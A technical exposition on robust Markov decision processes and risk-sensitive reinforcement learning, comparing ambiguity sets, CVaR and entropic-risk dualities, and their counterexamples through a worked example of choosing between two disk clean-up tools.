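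Coupling can make finding the best policy NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. This happens when the adversary has to decide in advance which states to spoil, even if each state's values can vary only along a line between two points. The proof shows that a fast algorithm would also solve the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link. The damage from spoiling one state depends on which others the adversary spoils, so an algorithm may have to compare a huge number of combinations. The difficulty goes away if only the rewards are uncertain. In *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu later described general coupled sets as computationally intractable.

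The 2012 paper also has a version that is easy to solve. The adversary decides as it goes along, the cap applies to the number of steps it spoils, and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. The algorithm adds the remaining budget d to the state and works backwards from the last step:

v(s, d) = max over a of min { nominal update with d left, worst update with d − 1 left }

When d reaches zero, only the nominal update remains. The agent must be able to recognise a deviation, as a helicopter pilot can recognise a storm.

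With D = 2, always using B on ten disks has a worst-case total of 8 × 8.5 + 2 × 1 = 70, and always using A has 68.2. With D = 3, A has the higher worst-case total, 67.3 compared with 62.5 for B. The cap D therefore matters as much as the ranges do. Mannor and colleagues give a formula for choosing D when deviations are independent. If each of 100 steps has a 2% chance of deviating, the probability of at most six deviations is at least 95%.

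One test of the method used a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop usually has about ten customers a day, but on occasional rush days it has 20, who all arrive at once. A policy that allowed for roughly the expected number of rushes did about as well as the best policy computed with the true probability of a rush. Policies that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse. The simulation suited the method because rushes were independent and the cap on how many the policy allowed for matched their frequency.

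Independence is a poor assumption for tool B. If its true failure rate is 30%, that rate applies to all ten disks, and the expected total is 10, as calculated with the rectangular set. The total of 70 calculated with a cap of two would be too optimistic. Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) point out that transition probabilities often share hidden causes, while existing methods for learning ambiguity sets typically treat them as independent.

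### The shape of the set

Most ambiguity sets contain every distribution within some distance of the nominal one. The choice of distance determines what the adversary may do.

| Set | What the adversary may do | Can it use an outcome with zero nominal probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Move up to a fraction ρ of the probability from any outcomes to any others | Yes |
| Bounded probability ratio | Multiply the probability of any outcome by at most k | No |
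| Kullback–Leibler, measured from the nominal model | Reweight the possible outcomes, at a cost that depends on the ratios of new to old probabilities | No |
| Wasserstein | Move probability, at a cost equal to the amount times the distance | Yes, if it is near enough |

A total-variation constraint limits how much probability the adversary can move, but not how far. If a robot normally ends up one square ahead and the limit is a tenth, the adversary can move a tenth of the probability to the next square or to the far side of the building. Ignoring distance is often unrealistic, but it is simple and guards against rare disasters that the nominal model gets badly wrong.

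A bounded ratio can't turn a very rare outcome into a common one. With k = 2, a failure rate of 0.1% can rise only to 0.2%. A's rate rises from 10% to 20% and B's from 5% to 10%, giving scores of 4 and 7. These match the CVaR scores at α = 0.5 because the two objectives are equivalent when k = 1/α.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from the nominal distribution q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) ln [p(s′)/q(s′)]

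The most damaging distribution within a given KL radius multiplies each outcome's nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially as the outcome gets worse. A radius of 0.05 lets the adversary raise A's failure rate to 20.7% and B's to 13.2%. An outcome with zero nominal probability stays at zero however large the radius, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) also uses chi-square distance, which has the same restriction.

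The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe a "likelihood" set that contains every p for which D(f‖p) is small enough, where f is the list of observed frequencies. Each p in this set must give some probability to every observed outcome, and it may also give some to unobserved ones. For B, with no failures in 18 uses, a likelihood set at roughly 95% confidence allows failure rates up to about 10%. A set that limits D(p‖f) instead allows only 0%.

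Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart outcomes are. Moving 10% of the probability by one metre counts the same as moving 1% by ten metres. This suits a robot whose wheels slip slightly. But the designer has to define the distance between any two states, and it isn't obvious how far a tidy disk is from one with its files missing.

### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

Chi and colleagues call a decision process distributionally robust when an adversary picks transition probabilities from a ball around the nominal ones. "Distributionally" refers to the distribution of the next state.

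In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) treat the unknown transition probabilities as random and let the adversary choose their distribution, which is a distribution over models. The designer restricts that choice with nested confidence sets, each with its own probability.

For example, suppose a designer is 95% sure that B's failure rate is at most 15% and 99.8% sure that it is at most 30%. In the worst distribution that fits these beliefs, the failure rate has a 95% chance of being 15%, a 4.8% chance of being 30% and a 0.2% chance of being 100%. The average failure rate is 15.9%, so B scores 5.2, compared with 1 under the full range. A scores 6.3 if its corresponding limits are 12% and 13%. The agent still prefers A, but it no longer acts as if the most extreme plausible rate were certain.

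In this one-step example, the result is the same as if the adversary had chosen 15.9% directly. Xu and Mannor proved that, in general, their problem similarly reduces to a standard robust decision process with a single set. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the approach to much more general restrictions on the adversary's distribution.

### Charging the adversary

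A hard boundary treats a model just inside the set as entirely possible and one just outside as impossible. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, study a soft version that allows every model but charges the adversary for departing from the nominal one:

V(s) = max over a of min over p of { r(s,a) + γ ( E_p[V(s′)] + D(p, nominal) ) }

D can be any suitable measure of departure. The penalty is added to the agent's reward, so the adversary changes the probabilities only when doing so lowers the agent's return by more than the penalty raises it. A hard set is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Zhang and colleagues recommend the soft penalty when nobody has specified a set.

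Suppose the adversary's penalty is ten times the KL divergence. Its best choice against A is to raise the failure rate from 10% to 69%. The expected return drops to −10.7, and adding the penalty of 10.0 gives a total of −0.7. This equals A's entropic score at β = 0.1, and the equality holds in general for KL penalties.

Ellsberg's rule for bets on urns also limits the adversary. When the best estimate has a weight of 1/4, the adversary in effect controls the remaining 3/4 of the probability.

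### How large the set should be

The plausible ranges made A the best choice after D because B's range was much wider. If the designer instead gives every action a total-variation ball with a radius of 0.1, the adversary can add 10 percentage points to each tool's failure rate. Asking a person has only one possible outcome, so the adversary cannot shift probability away from it.

| Action | Nominal mean | Worst case in the plausible range | Worst case with a radius of 0.1 |
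|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar script | 7 | 6.1 | 4 |
| B: newer tool | 8.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| C: ask a person | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B now wins. D scores 7 or 10, depending on whether the model lists failure as an outcome. Changing the radius to ρ lowers both tools' scores by 30ρ, so A never overtakes B until both are certain to fail. As ρ grows, the ranking changes only when asking a person overtakes A, at about 0.13, and then B, at about 0.18. The other shapes of set don't help either if they have the same size for both tools. A worst case favours the familiar action only if the set is wider where data are scarce.

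Iyengar gives a formula for sizing the set from data. For a KL set, the radius is a number that depends on the confidence level and the count of possible next states, divided by twice the number of observations. At 95% confidence with two outcomes, the radius is 3.84/(2 × 1,000) = 0.0019 for A and 3.84/(2 × 18) = 0.107 for B. With central estimates of 10% and 5%, the worst-case failure rates are 11.9% and 17.8%, and A beats B by 6.4 to 4.7. The two tie at a confidence level just below 70%, and B wins at lower levels, so the preference for the familiar tool still depends on the confidence level the designer chooses.

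Schnitzer and colleagues explain that sets sized this way also come with a guarantee. If the set contains the true model with 95% confidence, then with the same confidence the agent's real expected return is at least its robust value. Iyengar advises against simple geometric distances such as the Euclidean one, because they have no statistical basis and it is nearly impossible to choose their size sensibly. *Beyond Confidence Regions*, by contrast, calls such distances a convenient way to define a set.

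Iyengar measured the effect of this caution on randomly generated problems in which an agent had to decide when to stop a process. At 95% confidence, the robust policy's value under the nominal model was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The worst-case comparison somewhat favors the robust policy, because he measured it over the same set of models he had used to compute that policy. He suggested that the loss under the nominal model was small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

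A fixed radius makes more sense when the data come from a simulator. Ramesh and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose designers can't model every variation in road conditions, brightness and tyre pressure. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the simulator behaves, but they don't correct its differences from real roads. The designer therefore has to set the radius by judging how wrong the simulator might be, and many observations of an action are no reason to reduce it. If the records for A and B came from a test machine, the designer might need to allow for both limited data and differences between the test machine and real ones. Adding 10 percentage points to the upper end of each plausible range gives A a score of 3.1 and B a score of −2, so the familiar script is barely ahead of asking a person.

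## Proofs that risk aversion and robustness can coincide

In the clean-up example, a limit on probability ratios gave the same scores as CVaR, and a penalty based on KL divergence gave the same score as entropic risk. Both matches follow from general theorems that pair a risk measure with an adversary. The pairing depends on how many steps the task has and what the adversary can remember.

### CVaR as a worst case

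The basic theorem for CVaR concerns a single gamble X in which outcome ω has nominal probability p(ω):

CVaR_α(X) = min over q of E_q[X], with q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every ω

Here q ranges over probability distributions. The mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes is therefore the lowest mean an adversary can produce without making any outcome more than 1/α times as likely.

The adversary does the most damage by raising the probability of the worst outcome to its cap, then that of the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. These outcomes had a total nominal probability of α, so each is now 1/α times as likely, and all better outcomes get probability zero. This is the same calculation as averaging over the worst fraction α. If the last outcome fits only partly, the adversary splits it as Rockafellar's definition does.

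At α = 0.5, B's failure probability doubles from 5% to 10%, which gave the earlier score of 7. At α = 0.1, B's failure probability rises from 5% to 50%, which gives −5, and A's rises from 10% to 100%, which gives −20. All three scores match the CVaR scores calculated directly.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* calls 1/α a perturbation budget. At α = 1 the budget is 1, so the adversary cannot change anything and the score is the plain mean.

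Every other coherent risk measure is likewise the lowest mean over its own set of distributions. Conversely, the lowest mean over any fixed set of distributions meets all four requirements for coherence. Grand-Clément explains that a measure that is concave but does not scale in proportion to the stakes, such as entropic risk, corresponds to penalizing the adversary for the distribution it chooses instead of restricting it to a fixed set.

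KL sets also have a matching risk measure, the entropic value at risk. At level α, it is the worst mean within a KL radius of ln(1/α). The radius of 0.05 in the earlier example corresponds to α = 0.95, and A and B score about 3.8 and 6.0. At the same α, this measure is at least as cautious as CVaR. CVaR's adversary can't multiply any probability by more than 1/α, so every distribution it can choose has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/α) and is also in the KL set.

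The theorem also implies that a CVaR agent with a single α cannot reproduce the preference for the familiar script. The agent that guarded against plausible ranges let A's failure rate rise from 10% to 13%, a factor of 1.3, and B's from 5% to 30%, a factor of 6. A's resulting score of 6.1 is its CVaR at α = 0.77, and B's score of 1 is its CVaR at α = 0.17. If the designer used 0.17 for both, A's failure rate would rise to 60% and its score would drop to −8. An ordinary CVaR agent is robust against an adversary with the same budget everywhere, however much evidence supports each estimate. To reproduce the preference, the designer has to set a separate budget for each action. Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define a measure whose budget can differ for each state and action.

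### A new budget at every step

Osogami (2012) proved in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* that iterated CVaR is equivalent to a robust decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. For every state and action, the adversary may multiply the probability of each next state by up to 1/α. "Equivalent" means that the two problems have the same best action in every state, whatever the model's parameters.

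The cleaning tool from the previous section illustrates one step of the argument. Using it gave an immediate reward of −1 and led to a clean disk (worth 10), a half-cleaned disk (worth 4) or lost files (worth −20), with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes includes all the lost files, all the half-cleaned disks and enough clean disks to make up the remaining probability of 0.2. Its mean is 1.6. An adversary with a budget of 2 doubles the probabilities of lost files and a half-cleaned disk to 0.2 and 0.4, which leaves 0.4 for a clean disk and also gives a mean of 1.6. With γ = 0.9, both updates are −1 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 0.44. Both agents therefore leave the disk alone, which was worth 2.

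For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Osogami works backwards through the task. CVaR is translation invariant, so the reward already collected can be separated out as a constant. The duality theorem then turns what remains into a worst case over the next state, so the risk-averse and robust problems have the same Bellman equations. Grand-Clément gives the corresponding result for discounted tasks that never end, where any coherent risk measure applied step by step yields a rectangular set.

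If the immediate reward is also random, Osogami applies the risk measure separately to the reward and to the value of the next state. The matching adversary has one budget for the reward and another for the transition. The usual iterated objective treats the two together, so a designer worried about errors in both has a reason to prefer Osogami's version.

Osogami also found the plain ratio set inflexible. With a small α, the adversary gives the good outcomes no probability at all, and with a large α it may be too weak. The remedy is to average CVaR over several levels. For instance, half of B's mean plus half of its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1.75. The matching adversary has a limit on the total probability it can give to the worst fraction t of outcomes:

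g(t) = 0.5t + 0.5 min(10t, 1)

B's failures make up the worst 5%, and g(0.05) = 0.275. A failure probability of 27.5% again gives a score of 1.75. Osogami proved the equivalence for all measures of this type, each with its own concave function g.

Because the budget renews at each step, an iterated measure can depend on how the designer divides a task into steps. Suppose a tool fails once in a hundred uses. At α = 0.1, the adversary raises that to 10%, and the score is 7. Now suppose the tool first gives a warning in one use out of ten, then fails after one in ten of those warnings. The distribution of returns is the same, but the adversary can now make the warning certain at the first step and the failure certain at the second, which lowers the score to −20.

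Entropic risk at β = 0.1 gives 8.25 either way. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, it is the only measure that works step by step and still depends only on the distribution of the return. (This counts its two limits, the mean and the worst possible return, which are the only coherent measures with both properties.)

### Exponential utility and a charge on the adversary

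The equivalence for entropic risk uses a charge:

−(1/β) ln E_p[exp(−βX)] = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/β) D(q‖p) }

D is the KL divergence. The proof takes only a few lines. Let q\* be the distribution that multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−βX) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting it into the definition of the divergence gives, for every q,

E_q[X] + (1/β) D(q‖p) = entropic score + (1/β) D(q‖q\*)

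The last term is zero when q equals q\* and positive otherwise. So q\* is the adversary's best choice, and the minimum is the entropic score.

For B at β = 0.1, the nominal probabilities of 0.05 for failure and 0.95 for success become weights of 0.369 and 0.349. After rescaling, the failure probability is 0.514. The expected return under this distribution is −5.42, and the divergence is 0.872, which gives the adversary a penalty of 8.72. The expected return plus the penalty is 3.30, which equals B's entropic score.

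The weight on the divergence must be 1/β, as it is in Zhang and colleagues. Osogami's formula uses β instead, which is correct only when β = 1. At β = 0.1, a penalty of a tenth of the divergence would let the adversary make failure almost certain, and B would score −19.7. This error does not affect the rest of Osogami's argument.

That argument extends the result to many steps. Without discounting, the static and iterated entropic scores agree, and the adversary's expected penalties at each step add up to its penalty for the whole episode. Its choice in one state does not affect the penalty in another, so it can decide state by state. When the agent uses B on two disks, the adversary raises the failure probability to 0.514 and incurs a penalty of 8.72 on each disk, and the score is 6.60. With exponential utility, unlike CVaR, a designer therefore does not have to choose between a single score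 for the whole return and an adversary that the Bellman equation can handle.

D. H. Jacobson related exponential criteria in the control of linear systems to games against an opponent in 1973, before the link was used in reinforcement learning. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces the exponential form to that work and to Peter Whittle's extensions of 1981 and 1990. It credits Lars Peter Hansen and coauthors with reinterpreting the form in 1999 as a preference for robustness.

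*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who fears that the data come from a distorted version of the model. A limit on relative entropy (KL divergence) bounds the distortions. The paper connects several games of this kind to max-min expected utility, an economic theory in which people judge a choice by its lowest expected utility over a set of beliefs.

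Suppose, for example, that the return is normally distributed with mean μ and variance s². The adversary's best choice is the same distribution shifted down by βs². The penalty for this shift adds βs²/2 back to the score, which is therefore μ − βs²/2. We can describe this agent as averse to variance, with λ = β/2, or as expecting returns to fall short of the model's forecast, and we cannot tell from its choices which description is right.

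### One budget for the whole episode

Static CVaR applies the duality theorem to entire episodes, so the adversary may make no complete path more than 1/α times as likely. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, translated this into a limit on changes to individual transitions. Let δ_t be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of the transition at step t. Along every path, the factors must satisfy

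δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

Their Proposition 1 shows that static CVaR equals the worst expected return under this constraint. So a policy with a static CVaR of 50 at α = 0.5 would have an expected return of at least 50 in any environment where no episode is more than twice as likely as in the model.

The two-disk example with script A and α = 0.1 shows the effect of sharing a budget. The adversary can use its whole budget of 10 to make the first failure certain. The probability of the second failure then stays at its nominal 10%, and the expected total is −20 + 7 = −13, the static CVaR found earlier. An adversary with a new budget of 10 for the second disk makes both failures certain and lowers the expected total to −40.

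*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes an extra state variable that tracks the remaining budget. But Chow and colleagues' planning algorithm, which uses such a variable, can return a suboptimal policy. The same work interprets static CVaR as either aversion to chance under a correct model or protection against errors in the model.

Over a long episode, the budgets are enormously different. At α = 0.5, ten steps allow an iterated adversary to make a path 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, while the static adversary still has a factor of 2. The difference in scores is much smaller at this level of α, but it grows quickly as α falls:

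| Ten uses of script A | Score | Failure rate that would give the same expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 10% |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.5 | 49 | 17% |
| Iterated CVaR, α = 0.5 | 40 | 20% |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | 15 | 28% |
| Iterated CVaR, α = 0.1 | −200 | 100% |

Chow and colleagues compare their constraint with Mannor and colleagues' cap on the number of deviations. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors in the CVaR constraint into a sum, so in both cases the adversary has a limited total to divide among the steps. The cap lets each deviation be as large as the set for that state allows, while the CVaR constraint allows any number of deviations but larger ones use up more of the total.

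A fixed error in an estimate uses up the budget quickly. If A really fails 13% of the time, ten failures in a row are 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as likely as the model implies. A budget of 2 does not cover this environment, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. The static score at α = 0.5 is still a safe estimate here, since the score is 49 and the true expected total would be 61. But a designer who relied on the guarantee alone would need an α of about 0.07 to cover this error of three percentage points.

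Confusing the two budgets can lead to a false claim of equivalence. Ni and Lai consider an agent that optimises CVaR while also guarding against models that raise any transition probability by a factor of up to K, and they conclude that CVaR at level α/K gives the same result. This is correct for a single step. With α = 0.5 and K = 2, the adversary raises B's failure rate from 5% to 10%, CVaR then doubles it to 20%, and the score is 4, the same as under CVaR at α = 0.25.

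However, Ni and Lai state the result for whole episodes, where it fails because the factor K is available at every step. With α = 1, K = 10 and two uses of A, the worst-case expected return is −40, while static CVaR at α/K = 0.1 is −13.

### An adversary that remembers the path

Chow and colleagues' proposition also needs a correction. As they state it, each factor δ_t depends only on the step and the two states that the transition connects. Their proof replaces the product of these factors with an arbitrary function of the whole path, but not every function of the path is such a product.

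The following calculation comes from none of these papers, but it can be checked by hand. The agent tosses two fair coins, each of which costs 0 or 1. The state between the tosses is the same whatever the first coin cost. The total cost is 2 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. At α = 3/4, the worst three quarters are the cases in which at least one coin costs 1. The average cost there is (2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2)/(3/4) = 4/3, so the CVaR in terms of rewards is −4/3.

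The budget is 1/α = 4/3, so the adversary can raise each path's probability from 1/4 to at most 1/3.

| Costs of the two coins | Nominal probability | Adversary with memory | Adversary without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, then 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0, then 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Expected total cost | 1 | 4/3 | 7/6 |

An adversary with memory raises the probability that the first coin costs 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, a factor of 4/3. If the first coin does cost 1, that factor has used up the budget, so the second coin stays fair. If the first coin costs nothing, the adversary has lowered that outcome's probability from 1/2 to 1/3, a factor of 2/3. That leaves a factor of 2, enough to make the second coin cost 1 for certain.

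Without memory, the adversary has to use the same probability for the second coin whatever the first coin's result. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second coins cost 1. The limits on the paths require xy ≤ 1/3, x(1 − y) ≤ 1/3 and (1 − x)y ≤ 1/3, so neither x nor y can exceed 2/3. The largest possible expected cost, x + y, is then 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. A calculation restricted to adversaries without memory would put the agent's score at −7/6, which is better than its true CVaR.

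Grand-Clément avoids the problem by letting the transition probabilities depend on the whole history. Any distribution over paths can be split into a first transition, a second transition given the first, and so on, so a history-dependent adversary can produce every distribution used in the duality theorem. If the policy uses only the time, the current state and the reward so far, the adversary needs only the same information, because CVaR weights an episode by its total return. Chow and colleagues' statement is therefore correct if the state already records the running reward, which Bäuerle and Ott added so that the agent could plan.

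The identity holds for each deterministic policy, so the deterministic policy with the best static CVaR is also the best against this adversary. For the identity to hold when a policy chooses actions at random, the adversary must also be able to alter the agent's action probabilities.

The equivalence is exact, but it involves an unusual kind of model error. In the example, the second coin's odds get worse for the agent exactly when the first coin lands in its favor. When a tool's failure rate is misjudged, the error is the same whether or not the last use went well. Static CVaR protects against some of these more ordinary errors, as the ten uses of A showed, but its worst case is usually not one of them.

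### Other convex measures of risk

Zhang and colleagues proved an equivalence that covers a much wider class of measures in discounted tasks that never end. In reward form, they require a measure ρ to be monotone, translation invariant and concave. Concavity means that if the agent blends two returns, receiving part of each, the blend scores at least as well as the corresponding average of their scores. CVaR and entropic risk both qualify. The risk-sensitive Bellman equation is

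V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ ρ(V(s′)) }

where ρ scores the value of the next state under the nominal probabilities p. The matching adversary can choose any distribution q, at a charge of

D(q, p) = max over V of { ρ(V) − E_q[V] }

The penalty for q is the largest amount by which the score ρ can exceed the mean under q, over all assignments of values to the next states. If the penalty were any smaller, the adversary could push the agent's value below ρ for some assignment. For CVaR, the penalty is zero when q stays within the ratio limit and infinite otherwise, so the adversary can only choose q within that limit. For entropic risk, the penalty is the KL divergence divided by β.

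With this penalty, the risk-sensitive equation and the soft robust equation from the previous section are identical. Each update shrinks errors by a factor of γ, so the equation has only one solution, and the two agents assign the same values to all states and actions. The theorem also shows that the agent can act optimally without randomness and that the adversary can keep the same transition probabilities throughout. Neither the agent nor the adversary therefore needs memory, unlike with static CVaR.

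The equivalence is cleaner than earlier ones because Zhang and colleagues score each action separately and then average the scores. An older approach, the Markov risk measure, treats the agent's random choice of action as part of the gamble. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide between asking a person, worth 3, and using B, whose CVaR at α = 0.5 is 7. Zhang and colleagues' method gives 5. Under the Markov risk measure, the worst half of the outcomes consists of B's failures and most of the cases in which the agent asks, so the score is only 1.85.

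In the older approach, the set the adversary chooses from generally changes with the policy, whereas robust decision processes normally have a fixed set. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the penalty on the adversary does not depend on the policy. But this means the value of a randomised policy is no longer a consistent measure of risk applied to its total return, although the two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

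The equivalence can simplify learning from stored data. With a KL charge, a direct robust method would have to work out the adversary's distribution for each state and action. Zhang and colleagues instead learn the average

Z(s,a) = E[exp(−βV(s′))]

where the next states come from the nominal model, as they do in the data. The value of the action is then r(s,a) − (γ/β) ln Z(s,a). By contrast, the policy gradient for the same objective is an average over episodes from the adversary's model, which is very hard to estimate from nominal data.

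Even the easier method may need very many samples. Compared with a bound for learning without risk aversion, Zhang and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of (exp(β/(1 − γ))/β)² and a worse dependence on how well the data cover the relevant states. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 740 at β = 0.1 and almost 500 million at β = 1. Zhang and colleagues recommend a β of roughly 1 − γ. They do not know whether the exponential growth is unavoidable in their setting or an artefact of the proof, although results for similar problems suggest it is unavoidable.

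### Standard deviation and chi-squared sets

The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation is not monotone, so no adversary matches it in general. It does match one for small enough changes. The chi-squared distance of q from p is Σ (q(ω) − p(ω))²/p(ω). If the adversary must keep this distance to at most r, then

worst-case mean ≥ E[X] − √(r Var(X))

This is the reward form of a bound in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), and it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The change in the mean is the sum of (q − p)(X − E[X]) over all outcomes, and the inequality limits this sum to at most √r times the standard deviation.

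Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, worked out when the bound is exact. The most damaging change lowers an outcome's probability in proportion to how far it lies above the mean. The adversary can make that change as long as no probability becomes negative, which requires

√r × (largest outcome − mean) ≤ standard deviation

(Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of 1/2 in the distance, so their version has a 2 under the square root.) For r = 0.1, both clean-up tools satisfy the condition. The adversary raises A's failure rate to 19.5% and B's to 11.9%, which gives scores of 4.2 and 6.4. Each score is exactly that tool's mean minus 0.32 standard deviations.

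Where the condition fails, the robust score is more sensible. In an earlier example, asking a person yielded 3 nine times out of ten and 33 the tenth time, for a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 9. At r = 0.25, the formula gives 6 − 0.5 × 9 = 1.5, which is lower than any possible outcome. The adversary can at most remove the chance of 33, so the robust score is 3. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes the general point that the robust version is coherent and penalises only the downside.

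Most other smooth divergences behave like the chi-squared distance when the set is small. A KL divergence is roughly half the chi-squared distance, so a KL radius of 0.05 should resemble r = 0.1. This KL set gave failure rates of 20.7% for A and 13.2% for B, about one percentage point higher than the chi-squared set. For small sets, the choice between these divergences matters much less than the choice of radius.

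Duchi and Namkoong studied statistical learning rather than sequential decisions, and they let the radius shrink in proportion to 1/n for a sample of n observations. The penalty is then a multiple of the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by √n. For bounded outcomes, they proved that the probability of exact equality approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

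Sizing the set this way changes the ranking of the tools. Using the estimated failure rates of 10% and 5%, the standard error is 9/√1,000 = 0.28 for A and 6.54/√18 = 1.54 for B. With a penalty of two standard errors, A scores 6.4 and B scores 5.4. A scores higher for any penalty above about 1.2 standard errors. Because the designer has divided the variance by the number of observations, the formula that earlier penalized variable outcomes now penalizes the uncertainty of a small sample.

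The result depends on using an estimate of 5% for B. Duchi and Namkoong centre their set on the observed frequencies, which for B include no failures. The sample variance is then zero, so the penalty is zero at any radius and B scores the full 10.

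## Counterexamples to the equivalence and to the algorithms built on it

Each theorem so far pairs a risk measure with one particular adversary. These theorems don't imply that every robust agent behaves like some risk-averse agent. The two clean-up tools are a counterexample to that broader claim.

Under the nominal model, script A and tool B have the same two possible outcomes, but B fails half as often, so B is at least as likely as A to reach any given return. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Any score that respects dominance and depends only on the distribution of returns must rank B at least as high as A, however risk-averse the score is.

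For a monotone score, the proof uses one random number between 0 and 1 for both tools. A fails when the number is below 0.10, and B fails when it is below 0.05. Each tool's failure probability is unchanged, and B's return is never lower than A's, so by monotonicity B's score is at least as high as A's. The actual tools may fail on different disks, but that doesn't affect a score that depends only on the distribution of returns.

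Jia, Xia and Zhao (2020) state in *Monetary Risk Measures* that a monotone, translation-invariant measure depends only on the distribution if and only if it respects dominance. They assume that a continuous random number like the one above is available. The result covers entropic risk and CVaR, and it doesn't require coherence. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (2022) confirms it for CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall.

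The argument doesn't apply to the variance penalty because the penalty isn't monotone, and *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) points out that a measure without monotonicity can't respect dominance. The penalty still ranks B above A, as the other scores do.

### Same odds, different evidence

A robust agent can prefer A. With KL sets sized by the number of observations, A scored 6.4 and B scored 4.7.

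A well-tested tool that has failed 49 times in 998 uses has the same estimated failure rate as B under the uniform prior, 50/1,000 or 5%. Every risk-sensitive score is therefore the same for both tools. At 95% confidence, however, the KL radius for the well-tested tool is only 0.0019, so its worst-case failure rate is 6.4% and its robust score is 8.1, compared with 4.7 for B. The robust scores differ because they depend on the number of observations, which the distribution of returns does not contain.

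A risk measure is law invariant if it depends only on the distribution of outcomes. An ambiguity set can also be law invariant. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) defines this property in terms of the factors by which the adversary multiplies nominal probabilities. If the set allows one pattern of factors, it also allows every pattern with the same distribution under the nominal model, so the adversary can apply the same distortion to any outcomes it chooses. According to a 2019 review, also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a law-invariant set always produces a law-invariant measure, and the converse holds if the set is convex and closed.

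The sets that match CVaR and entropic value at risk have this property, but it fails for a set that lets the adversary multiply B's failure rate by 3.6 and the well-tested tool's by only 1.3. The resulting score is still coherent, because the lowest mean over any fixed set is coherent, but it depends on more than the distribution of returns. The theorems therefore equate risk aversion with particular sets, which do not include those that favour familiar actions.

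The robust agent's preference for A also depends on the possibility that B could fail on disks where A would have worked. If the agent knew that B fails only on disks where A also fails, B would be at least as good as A in every model, so B's worst case would be no worse than A's.

The agent rejects B even though B has better odds. That advantage is only as reliable as the 5% estimate of B's failure rate, and under the uniform prior there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true rate is above 10%. For one ordinary disk, that seems a poor reason to give up 1.5 in expected return.

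It is a better reason if the agent will use the same tool on thousands of disks. In that case, a risk-averse agent can reach the same conclusion without an ambiguity set if it holds a belief over each tool's failure rate p. Over many disks, the average reward settles near 10 − 30p, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about p. In the worst tenth of cases, p averages about 16% for B and 12% for A, which gives a CVaR per disk of about 5.2 for B and 6.5 for A. B no longer dominates, because its failures are no longer independent. The dominance argument applies to a score computed under a single nominal model, which most risk-sensitive agents use.

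### The economists' version

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) makes a similar argument about Ellsberg's urns. Someone who gives each colour in Urn I a probability of 1/2 and treats known and unknown odds alike must value a bet on Urn I and a bet on Urn II equally. More risk aversion lowers the value of both bets equally, so they remain equal in value.

Grant and Kajii (2005), in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors*, ask which worst-case agents also make choices that depend on a single distribution. Such agents can reproduce the Allais paradox, in which people who know all the odds put a special value on certainty, but they can't reproduce the Ellsberg paradox.

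An earlier theorem by Massimo Marinacci had suggested that hardly any such agents exist. Suppose all the models in the set agree on the probability of one event that is neither impossible nor certain, such as a fair coin landing heads. Then, under some technical assumptions, a worst-case agent whose choices depend on a single distribution must be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. CVaR avoids this conclusion because its adversary can change the probability of any such event. At α = 0.5, it can raise the probability that a fair coin lands on the losing side to 1. A designer who wants an agent to trust the coin but doubt tool B therefore needs a different set of models from the one CVaR uses.

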